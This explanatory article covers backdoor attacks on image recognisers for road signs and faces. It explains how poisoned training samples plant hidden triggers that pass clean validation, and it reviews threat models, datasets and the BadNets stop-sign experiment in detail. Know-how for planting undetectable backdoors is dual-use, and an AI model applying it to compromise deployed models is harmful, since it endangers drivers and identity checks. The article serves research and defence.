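# Backdoors in neural networks that recognise traffic signs and faces

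## What is a backdoor in an image recogniser?

A backdoor in an image recogniser is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that stays inactive until a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The trigger can be a few white pixels in the corner of an image file, a sticker on a road sign or a particular pair of glasses. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when the trigger is present it outputs the target label, which is the class or identity that the attacker picked in advance. Some researchers call a backdoor a "Trojan", as Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) do in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*.

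Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017. Most later work on image backdoors has used convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Much of the field has since moved to transformers, a newer design. The definitions below apply to both, but convolutional networks are easier to work through by hand.

### From pixels to class scores

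A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In a grey image, each pixel has one number for its brightness, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A convolutional network is a long formula that takes this grid and outputs one score for each class it can recognise.

The recogniser does most of its computation with filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights. The program lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats this. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3×3 filter on a 7×7 image, which fits in 25 positions and so produces a 5×5 grid. The values in the grid are high where the patch resembles the filter's own pattern. A step called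 ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. The next layer runs its own filters over the resulting grids, and so on. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges and contrasts of colour, and those in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

In the last layer, each class has a weight for every output of the layer before, and the class's score is the weighted sum. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

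$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

A program sets the network's weights during training. The trainer collects labelled images and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The network is a single differentiable function from pixels to scores, as Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* puts it, so the program can calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. It changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't check whether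 a label is true, or whether the feature that lowered the loss has anything to do with road signs or faces.

### The joint objective

The simplest way for an attacker to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training images and change their labels to the target label. Each altered image is called a poisoned sample. For example, the experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) add a white square of 3×3 pixels to the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images from classes other than class 0, then relabel them all as "class 0". Training then runs as usual on the mixture of poisoned and unaltered images.

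Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the result as a sum of two losses. With $T(x)$ for an image $x$ after the attacker has added the trigger, and $t$ for the target label, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

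The first sum is small when the model classifies ordinary images correctly, and the second is small when it outputs the target label for images with the trigger. A large network can usually make both sums small, so the attacker does not have to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary images to make the backdoor work.

An attacker who can only add data cannot change the loss function. The victim's training software minimises both sums because it treats poisoned samples like any others. An attacker who runs the training can also weight the two sums. The objective in *CUBA* (2025), for example, has adjustable weights that balance the main task against the backdoor.

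The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of training samples. The 2026 experiments with the white square used rates of 5, 10 and 20%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of clean samples instead. Ten poisoned samples in a set of 100 give a rate of 10% by the first definition and about 11% by the second, but the difference is negligible at low rates.

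### One filter, worked through

Suppose a small network sorts grey pictures of road signs into "stop", "speed limit" and "warning". The trigger is a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner, and the target label is "speed limit". Suppose training on poisoned samples has produced one filter with nine weights of 1 and a bias of −8. The network keeps only this filter's highest output over the whole image.

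In a picture of a stop sign where every pixel has brightness 0.4, any 3×3 patch adds up to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. Adding the bias of −8 gives −4.4, which ReLU turns into 0. With the white trigger square pasted in, the filter gives 9 − 8 = 1 directly over the square. One step to the side, it covers six white pixels and three grey ones, which gives 7.2 − 8 = −0.8, and ReLU turns this into 0 too. The filter's highest output is therefore 1 with the trigger and 0 without it.

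Suppose that in the last layer the weight from this output to "speed limit" is 8, and the weights to the other two classes are 0. Suppose also that the rest of the network, which classifies signs normally, gives the stop sign scores of 5, 1 and 0 for the three classes, and that the little square does not change these scores.

| Class | Score, clean image | Probability | Score, with trigger | Probability |
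|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | 97.6% | 5 | 1.8% |
| Speed limit | 1 | 1.8% | 1 + 8 = 9 | 98.2% |
| Warning | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | under 0.1% |

The evidence for "stop" is still there, at full strength. The backdoor has simply outbid it.

The owner can't detect the backdoor by testing the network on clean images without a patch that bright. On those images the filter outputs 0, so the hidden weight of 8 adds nothing to any score, and the results are exactly the same as those of the same network without the backdoor. This is true however many such images the owner tests and however large the weight is.

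This filter is simpler than a real one. It would also fire on white sky or the sign's white lettering, because it responds to any patch with an average brightness above 0.89. But if such patches occur in the clean training images, each false alarm raises the first sum in the objective, so training adjusts the weights to make the filter more specific to the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019; first released in 2017) reports first-layer filters that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger in a backdoored network that reads handwritten digits. It did not find such filters in its road-sign model, where the trigger activated groups of neurons in a deeper layer.

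### Two numbers for one model

Because of this split behaviour, researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. It means little unless compared with the clean accuracy of the same network trained without a backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. An attacker wants the backdoor to leave clean accuracy unchanged and bring the attack success rate close to 100%.

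The second number, the attack success rate, is defined in two ways. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability over the whole test set. Guo and colleagues and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) exclude images that already belong to the target class. This stricter definition is better because it doesn't count correct classifications as successful attacks. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate model that has no backdoor and ignores the trigger would score 10% on the looser definition and 0% on the stricter one.

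Measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor can stamp the square onto a second copy of the test set, but a victim who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

### Three ways in

The first opportunity to insert a backdoor comes when the user has someone else train the network. Training large networks takes expensive hardware, so many users pay a cloud service to do it. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the user sends the trainer a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers, and gets back finished weights. A dishonest trainer knows every detail of the process, controls the images, labels, loss function and algorithm settings, and can write weights in directly. But the user fixes the architecture, so the trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to fit one into the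 existing layers. The user also keeps a validation set hidden from the trainer and accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on that set, though the worked example shows that this check gives little protection.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model that other developers download. Many developers use transfer learning. They take a network trained for another task, keep its early layers, which detect generally useful shapes, and retrain only the last layers on a smaller set of images for their own task. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. The attacker can publish a model after controlling all of its original training, or tamper with the saved weights of somebody else's model. Gu and colleagues checked the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular library of pretrained networks, and found 22 entries with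 no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file is the one its author published.

This attacker does not control the retraining. In the example, a new last layer would remove the weight of 8. The filter would survive, because its output on clean images is zero, so the correction that training computes for it from those images is also zero. The trigger can then still disturb the new scores, but it can no longer steer them to a label of the attacker's choice. Gu and colleagues therefore count any departure from the honest model's output as success in this setting.

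The last attacker has no access to the model. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assume an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the victim's training images and can only add a few poisoned samples to the training set. An insider on a data-collection team could do this, and Guo and colleagues point out that an outsider could too, by putting images on the internet and waiting for the victim to collect them. In face recognition experiments, Chen and colleagues reached attack success rates above 90% with about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000. This attacker needs the least knowledge and access, but the victim holds the poisoned data and can search it.

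In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and gives them the target label, so a stop sign with a sticker is labelled as a speed limit sign. Anyone who compares the image with its label can see the error. In clean-label poisoning, the altered images come from the target class and keep their correct label. This suits an attacker who does not control the labelling, and it passes a casual check. It is also harder to make work, presumably because the network can already classify these images from their ordinary content and so relies less on the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

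In all three positions, the attacker must also get the trigger into the picture when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

### Poisoning that only does damage, and adversarial examples

Older poisoning attacks corrupt the training data to make the model worse at everything, which can make a spam filter, for instance, useless. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that standard performance measures reveal it because accuracy drops. It also tends to require more altered data than a backdoor does. Chen and colleagues mention 20% of the training set as a typical share in earlier work, and *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) lists hidden-trigger backdoors among the attacks that generally need fewer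 altered samples.

Backdoors are more often confused with adversarial examples, which can also involve a stop sign with stickers on it. In an adversarial attack, the attacker takes a model whose training nobody has tampered with and computes a change to the input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to search for a pattern that works on that model, whereas with a backdoor the attacker chooses the pattern first and makes the model respond to it. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier adversarial attack on face recognition needed glasses with frames specially made for each wearer, while their backdoor could be triggered by an ordinary pair from a shop, worn by anyone who knew about it.

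A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. Guo and colleagues describe attacks whose trigger is an adversarial pattern, which the attacker computes to work across many images and then reinforces by poisoning the training data. A simple control is to show the same triggered pictures to a copy of the network trained without poisoning. If that copy also gets them wrong, the trigger may be covering an important part of the picture or acting as an adversarial example, so the errors should not be attributed to a backdoor.

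## Why test on traffic signs and faces, and on which images?

Papers on image backdoors tend to open with the example of a road sign or a face, but their experiments often use neither. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from the leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles. Only about 20% used the full ImageNet collection of everyday objects.

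In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, a typical case, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues motivate their work with a sticker that makes a network read a stop sign as a speed limit, which they say could have "lethal consequences". However, only one of the four datasets they test on shows road signs.

So signs and faces are more prominent in the reasons researchers give for this work than in their measurements. Some of those reasons are about what an attacker could really do, and others are about what is easy to test.

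### Stickers and printed glasses

Both examples come from work on adversarial examples, which fool a model without tampering with its training. In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed a pattern that would confuse a particular face recogniser and printed it on eyeglass frames. An attacker who wore the frames could avoid recognition or pass for somebody else. For most of the work, they assumed the attacker knew the inner workings of the recogniser. In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same group explained that they had chosen glasses because their attacker could change only the objects in front of the camera, not the image inside the system. The pattern therefore had to be one an ordinary printer could produce.

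Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues followed with stop signs in 2017. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), they stuck a subtly altered full-size poster over a stop sign, and their classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" in every test picture. They also tried stickers, which are easier to put up. A set disguised as graffiti caused errors in 73% of pictures, and a set that looked like abstract art produced the intended wrong label in all of them. But the researchers had trained their own classifier on only about 4,500 signs, and according to the article, the classifiers in real cars would probably be harder to fool.

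Backdoor researchers borrowed both the stickers and the glasses from earlier work. Chen and colleagues, whose backdoor responds to ordinary glasses, acknowledge that Sharif's group had used the same glasses patterns. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, complain that later sign research has mostly repeated the same baseline networks with the same black and white patches. For faces, *FACESEC*, a framework for testing how robust face recognisers are, uses the eyeglass frame as its representative physical attack. Repeating the same setups makes results easier to compare, but it is not evidence that a real attacker would use stickers or glasses.

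### Real risk or convenience?

The best reason for choosing these settings is that an attacker can physically change what the camera sees. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, and people choose what they wear on their faces. To add a trigger to a hospital scan, an attacker would probably have to get into the hospital's files. But much of the research doesn't test triggers in physical scenes. Jin and colleagues describe the attacks in their survey as mainly carried out in a "laboratory" environment, with standard datasets. Pasting pixels into an image file shows that the network can learn the trigger, but not that the trigger would still work at a distance, in glare or through a dirty lens.

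The consequences of an error are also easy to picture. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a scenario in which a small sticker makes nearby self-driving cars read a speed limit sign as a stop sign and brake in the middle of the road. A face recogniser that outputs the wrong name might unlock a door. These are real concerns, but the experiments rarely measure how serious an error would be. The attack success rate counts misreading a stop sign as a speed limit the same as misreading a speed limit as one 10 km/h higher, and it leaves out any other information the car has about the road.

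Traffic signs and faces are also convenient because the classes can be few and fixed. This is roughly true of real signs, since a country's traffic law lists them, and an attacker can be confident that a sign-recognition model has a class for "stop". For faces it is mostly a simplification made in experiments, many of which use closed-set identification, where the model matches a face to one of a fixed list of people it saw in training. Working systems more often compute an embedding, a list of numbers describing the face, and compare it with stored embeddings, so that their owners can add new people without retraining the model.

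Researchers may also choose traffic signs for reasons unrelated to cars. *Demon in the Variant* (2019), which explains its choice more openly than most papers, uses German road signs for its first results because the dataset is small enough for others to reproduce the experiments, is more varied than MNIST, and has more categories than CIFAR-10.

Research on model stealing offers a rough check on how far convenience alone can explain the popularity of road signs. Model stealing means copying a model by sending it queries and training on the answers, and it works the same way whatever the pictures show. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counted the datasets used in that research. CIFAR-10 came first with 38 papers, followed by MNIST with 21, and the German signs were fifth with 13. No face dataset was among the six most popular. Sign pictures are evidently used often even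 when the research has nothing to do with driving, so their use in backdoor papers is weak evidence of concern about road safety.

Whole-image classification is also convenient. Abbasi and colleagues attribute its dominance partly to its "relative simplicity". They report growing work on face recognition and on object detection, where a model has to find objects in a scene as well as name them.

### The datasets in brief

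| Dataset | What it shows | Images | Classes | Picture size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German road signs | 39,209 training, 12,630 test | 43 | 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, usually resized to 32×32 |
| US signs (LISA) | Road scenes | 6,889 training, 1,724 test, in one common version | 3 in that version | Whole scenes |
| Swedish signs | Road scenes | About 3,500 labelled signs | 5 as used for backdoors | Whole scenes |
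| TSRD | Chinese road signs | 4,170 training, 1,994 test | 58 | Cropped signs of varying size |
| YouTube Faces | Frames from 3,425 videos | About 620,000 | 1,595 people | Varying |
| PubFig | Public figures | 58,797 | 200 people | Varying |
| VGGFace2 | Faces from the web | Over 3.3 million | Over 9,000 people | Varying, often resized to 224×224 |
| CelebA | Celebrities | 202,599 | 10,177 people, 40 yes/no attributes | 178×218 in the aligned version |
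| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 10 | 32×32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 100,000 training, 10,000 validation, 10,000 test | 200 | 64×64 |
| ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 1,281,167 training | 1,000 | Varying, usually resized to 224×224 |

### Road signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) began as a competition at a neural network conference in 2011. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) calls it a commonly used benchmark in the backdoor literature and says that it simulates an application in vehicles. It simulates only the easier part of that application, because its images are already cropped around the signs, whereas a car would have to find and crop them itself.

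The traffic sign images come from a car driving past the signs. Stallkamp and colleagues (2011) started with about 133,000 labelled images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. They discarded every track (the series of images of one sign) with fewer than 30 images, and then every class with fewer than nine tracks. From each longer track they took 30 evenly spaced images, because a car records far more images of a sign when it drives past slowly.

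GTSRB therefore contains many more pictures than signs. Its 12,630 test images divide exactly into 421 tracks of 30, and its 39,209 training images are one short of 1,307 tracks. Stallkamp and colleagues (2012) give the total as 51,840 images, which is exactly 1,728 tracks. The test set averages about ten physical signs per class. Because the 30 pictures of each sign show the same weather and scratches, they are not independent tests, and a success rate reported to a tenth of a percent looks more precise than it is.

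According to the benchmark's page, *GTSRB dataset*, each real sign occurs only once, so a network that does well on the official test images has not simply memorised those signs. A validation set made by holding back random training images lacks this protection, because nearly every image held back will have close copies among those that remain.

The repeated frames may also make a backdoor easier to learn. If an attacker poisons a random 10% of the images, a typical track has three frames with the trigger and the wrong label, and 27 almost identical frames with no trigger and the right label. The trigger is then nearly the only visible difference between the two groups. The backdoor would presumably be harder to learn from 39,209 images of different signs, but this would need a separate experiment to confirm.

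The American set is closer to driving because its images are whole road scenes with a box drawn around each sign, so the model has to locate the sign before naming it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes the version in the table, which groups the signs into stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues used the boxes to scale a trigger to each sign, but they could not tilt it to match because the annotations do not record the sign's angle. They also took a backdoored network trained on the American set and retrained it to recognise the signs in the Swedish set.

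Researchers mostly use the Chinese set, TSRD, to check results from GTSRB, and the results can differ. *FIGhost* (2025), whose trigger is fluorescent ink on the sign, was better at making models misread signs when they had trained on TSRD, but better at making them overlook signs altogether on GTSRB. If results differ this much between two sets of road signs, a success rate from one of them is a poor guide to how well an attack would work on a third country's signs.

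Some researchers avoid photographed signs altogether. The US government's TrojAI programme, for example, pastes artificial signs onto street backgrounds.

### Faces

YouTube Faces has the same kind of repetition as GTSRB, but more of it. The average video has about 180 frames and the average person appears in about two videos, so hundreds of images may show someone with the same haircut in the same room. If an experimenter splits the frames randomly into training and test sets, the network can score well by recognising the room. Its clean accuracy is then weak evidence that it would recognise the same person a month later. The dataset still suits backdoor experiments because it has many people and many images of each.

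Experiments on PubFig use far fewer images, and the images are more varied, because its makers collected photographs of public figures from the web. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists it among the common face datasets for adversarial work, alongside GTSRB and LISA for signs. PubFig's makers published only links to the photographs, and links can stop working, so two laboratories that report results on PubFig may have trained on different pictures.

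Other face datasets have disappeared because of how their makers collected the images. MegaFace, which *Demon in the Variant* used, went offline after criticism that it contained people's photographs without their consent. This is a particular loss for backdoor research because the MegaFace test was more realistic than most. The model had to find pictures of a given person in a collection that included a million images of strangers. Researchers can no longer get the official data to repeat that experiment, and those who still have a copy have to decide whether to use it.

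VGGFace2 is large, but backdoor researchers seldom use all of it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) keeps 18 people, with 450 training and 100 test images each. *Mask and Restore* (2023) keeps 170. Telling 18 people apart is much easier than telling 9,000 apart. Using fewer people also lets a clean-label attacker poison a larger share of the training set, because such an attacker can alter only images of the target person. That person supplies 5.6% of the training set when there are 18 people, but would supply only about 0.01% if there were 9,000 with the same number of images each. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit with images of objects. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, poisoning every image of a class gave a poisoning rate of only 1%, and on ImageNet they could not reach the rates they had used for other attacks.

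CelebA needs the most care. *BEAGLE* (2023), a paper on backdoor forensics, describes it as a face attributes dataset, and its 40 attribute labels record things like whether a person is smiling. Many backdoor papers combine three of these labels (heavy makeup, smiling, and mouth slightly open) into eight classes. A trigger can then make the network classify a picture of someone with no makeup, not smiling and mouth closed as some other combination. This attack has nothing to do with identity. The same woman can belong to different classes in different photographs, and the attack would not let anyone pass for her. CelebA does contain identity labels, so a researcher could use it for recognition, but a paper that lists CelebA as its face experiment may not have done so.

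None of these collections was designed for studying physical triggers, so one group photographed ten volunteers wearing real objects for its experiments.

### Frogs, fish and golf balls

CIFAR-10's ten classes include frogs, ships and trucks, but no road signs or human faces. Researchers nevertheless use the dataset to support claims about cars and identity checks. Its images come from a larger collection of 80 million tiny images, according to *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020).

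There is a fair argument for testing on general image sets such as CIFAR-10. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whatever else the picture shows. The network architectures are often the same too: *BEAGLE* uses the same four for GTSRB as for CIFAR-10. It would be odd to expect an attack that fails on CIFAR-10 to work on traffic signs. CIFAR-10 networks are also quick enough to train hundreds of times. Tests on ImageNet, which has larger pictures, check whether an attack or defence works only on small images.

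Pairing CIFAR-10 with GTSRB makes the test more demanding. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) explains that CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class and all its images are one size, while GTSRB has uneven classes and images of many sizes. The paper tunes its defences on CIFAR-10 and applies them unchanged to GTSRB, which tests whether they work on data they weren't tuned on.

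Experiments on pictures of frogs support the claim that backdoors are possible in networks that read traffic signs, but the numbers carry over much less well. Kolouri and colleagues found that feeding random noise to a network and examining its output was enough to expose backdoors on MNIST but was unreliable on GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues moved from MNIST to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet, many defences stopped working or ruined the model's accuracy. Passing tests only on digits and frogs is therefore little evidence that a defence will protect a sign reader.

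Training can also differ between datasets in smaller ways that a table of results would not show. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) randomly mirrors CIFAR-10 pictures during training, a standard way to add variety, but does not mirror the road signs. Mirroring a picture of a frog doesn't affect its label, but mirroring a "keep right" arrow changes its meaning to "keep left". If the trigger is already in the picture, mirroring also moves it from one corner to the other, so the CIFAR-10 network is trained on a trigger in two positions and the sign network on a trigger in one.

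"ImageNet" can mean several things, too. Tiny ImageNet, which *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes as a compact variant, has a fifth of the classes and 500 training pictures for each. Others cut the collection down to ten classes, but not the same way:

- *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* has 10,041 training and 2,600 test images, shrunk to 64×64 pixels.
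- *Mask and Restore* takes the first ten classes in alphabetical order, at 224×224, with about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 for testing.
- *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* uses ImageNette, a selection of ten classes that are easy to tell apart, at 256×256. They include a fish called the tench, a church and a golf ball.

The ten-class versions of ImageNet add little to CIFAR-10 beyond larger pictures. Telling a golf ball from a church is easier than classifying images from the full ImageNet, where many of the thousand classes are breeds of dog.

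### Signs from four countries

Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer (2019), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, tested on several sets of road signs. The most detailed account of their design is in Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), an earlier paper also titled *SoK*. Rehman and colleagues used Belgian, Chinese, French and German signs. The trigger was a white or yellow square or star, and the poisoning rates were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 12.5%. On a set the size of GTSRB, that means altering between about 390 and 4,900 images. An outsider could plausibly slip 390 altered images into a collection, while 4,900 better fits an attacker who runs the training.

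Jin and colleagues report that the poisoning caused a large drop in accuracy in both kinds of model that Rehman's group tried, convolutional networks and support vector machines. Support vector machines are an older type of classifier that works on features computed beforehand. The drop presumably refers to pictures with the trigger, since a backdoor that ruined accuracy on ordinary signs would be easy to notice. That the attack also worked on the older classifiers suggests that the weakness lies in learning from poisoned labels and not in anything peculiar to deep networks.

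The two accounts differ on what the study varied. Jin and colleagues say it varied the trigger's size and location, but the 2023 paper by Abad and colleagues lists size as "not considered" and position as fixed. The 2023 account is probably more reliable because it compares the settings of several studies item by item.

If the trigger was always at the same place in the picture, this is a weakness in the study, because sign pictures are cropped tightly and the trigger would nearly always be at the same place on the sign too. A network could learn to respond to a yellow square at the lower edge and ignore the same square higher up. Abad and colleagues raise this objection, and also criticise the study for using only a simple network and for not working out which properties of the trigger mattered most. Using signs from four countries is better than using signs from one, but it doesn't make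 up for keeping the trigger in one place.

### How large is the trigger, really?

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues trained 10,800 backdoored models on digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using patches that covered 4, 6 or 8% of the image. Patch size affected the attack success rate more than the poisoning rate did. Adding poisoned samples raised the success rate a lot when the patch was small but had little effect when it was large.

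Comparing papers by the trigger's size in pixels can mislead, because the pictures differ in size. A 3×3 square covers 0.9% of a 32×32 picture but only 0.02% of a 224×224 one. Kolouri and colleagues used 5×5 triggers on GTSRB, which cover 2.4% of the picture. The icons that *Mask and Restore* put on faces are larger, at 15×15 pixels, but cover under 0.5%.

Converting pixels into centimetres shows how large a trigger would be on a real object. GTSRB pictures have a border of about 10% around the sign, so in a 32×32 picture the sign is roughly 27 pixels wide. If the sign is 60 cm across, each pixel covers a little over 2 cm, and a 5×5 trigger corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm wide, which is believable on a road sign. On a face 16 cm wide that fills a 224×224 picture, a 15×15 icon would be about a centimetre across, closer in size to an earring than to a pair of glasses.

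The trigger's size is therefore reasonable in both cases, but it is often too sharp. The smallest GTSRB pictures are 15 pixels wide, and in a picture that small an 11 cm sticker would appear as a smudge less than three pixels across. Enlarging the picture to 32×32 would spread the smudge over more pixels without adding detail. A researcher who pastes the trigger on after resizing instead gets 25 crisp pixels on a sign so blurred that its lettering may be unreadable.

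## How was a stop sign made to read as a speed limit?

In August 2017 three researchers at New York University released a paper about BadNets, their name for networks trained to carry a backdoor. The paper became famous for a sign detector that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a yellow Post-it note on it. Gu and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2019 with the same sign results. In most of the experiments the attacker is the dishonest trainer described earlier, who must use the network structure the customer ordered.

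### Digits first

The team began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with two convolutional layers and no backdoor classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. They tried two triggers: a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so none could set off the backdoor by accident, but this can't be guaranteed for images of a road.

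The researchers planted the backdoor by dirty-label poisoning, adding altered copies of training images with false labels while keeping the originals. They used the single-pixel trigger to train a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the least successful of these networks, the backdoor failed on 0.09% of the images with the trigger. Error rates on ordinary digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than those of the network trained without the backdoor.

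Another version raised every digit by one, so that a 3 with the trigger became a 4. This is harder to learn than the backdoor in the earlier worked example, which adds a fixed bonus to one class, because the network has to recognise the digit and then shift the answer. It did so for over 99% of the images with the trigger. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of the network without a backdoor. The filters that seemed to detect only the trigger were in the first layer of these networks, both when the trigger was the single pixel and when it was the pattern.

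Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned samples between 10, 33 and 50%. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly less accurate on ordinary digits, but 10% was enough for the backdoor to work. They tried nothing lower, so 10% is not necessarily the minimum. Later the same year, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of 600,000.

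### The sign detector

For road signs, the team used Faster R-CNN, a standard network for finding objects in a scene. Five convolutional layers turn the whole picture into grids of features. A small network then uses those features to propose boxes that might contain a sign. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, use the features inside each box to classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. The attack changed only the network's weights, not its structure.

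The training and test data were 8,612 pictures of American roads. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each pasted near the bottom of the sign at about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, Gu and colleagues trained one detector to read stop signs as speed limits and another to give any sign a random wrong label. The detectors with "speed limit" as the target label scored as follows, in per cent:

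| Test | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs read correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

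The bomb trigger lowered overall accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points. The paper's introduction gives the loss as under 1%, which is true of the yellow square and the flower but not the bomb. The bomb's effect was much larger on clean speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The overall figures fit an average weighted by the number of signs, with speed-limit signs making up a little over a fifth of them, so a 12-point loss in that class lowers the total by less than 3 points.

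The other two triggers also hurt detection of speed-limit signs most, by 5.4 and 3.6 points, while neither of the other classes ever lost more than 1.9. One possible reason is that "speed limit" was the target label, so the class had to cover both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with something stuck on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a detector trained to give random wrong labels, with no single target, also lost 5.1 points on speed-limit signs.

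A customer who tested each class separately would have seen 76.3% for speed-limit signs next to 88.4% and 91.4% for the other two classes, which is odd enough to ask about. But speed-limit signs might simply be harder to read, and a customer who has paid somebody else to do the training has no clean detector for comparison. It is also unclear how much the per-class figures would vary between clean training runs, since the paper gives results for only one clean detector. An attacker who checked the classes before delivery could also have chosen the flower, which worked almost as well as the bomb and reduced accuracy much less.

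### How much of this is the backdoor?

A sticker on a sign can also confuse a detector that has no backdoor, so the paper tested one on signs with the yellow square used in the random-label attack. The square lowered its accuracy by 8 points, from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0%. The backdoored detector read only 1.3% of the signs with the square correctly. Guessing among the three classes would get about a third right, so the backdoored detector must still recognise the sign and then give it a different label. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, a larger loss than in any of the three stop-sign attacks.

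The stop-sign attack has no such control, as the paper doesn't report how often the honest detector misread a stop sign with a trigger as a speed limit. In the other experiment, the honest detector still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it can have misread at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The backdoored detector misread 90.3%, so most of its misreadings are due to the backdoor.

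The researchers then stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it while no cars were around, and removed the note. The backdoored detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was the first demonstration of a sign backdoor with a real object, and it showed that a detector trained on pasted squares can respond to actual paper. But one photograph of one sign doesn't establish a success rate over different distances, angles and weather, which later studies of physical triggers had to measure.

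### Neurons that fire for the trigger

The sign detectors had no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the signs, and the triggers on them, appear in the pictures at many sizes and angles. A small fixed filter would miss most of these, so the network may detect the trigger over several layers.

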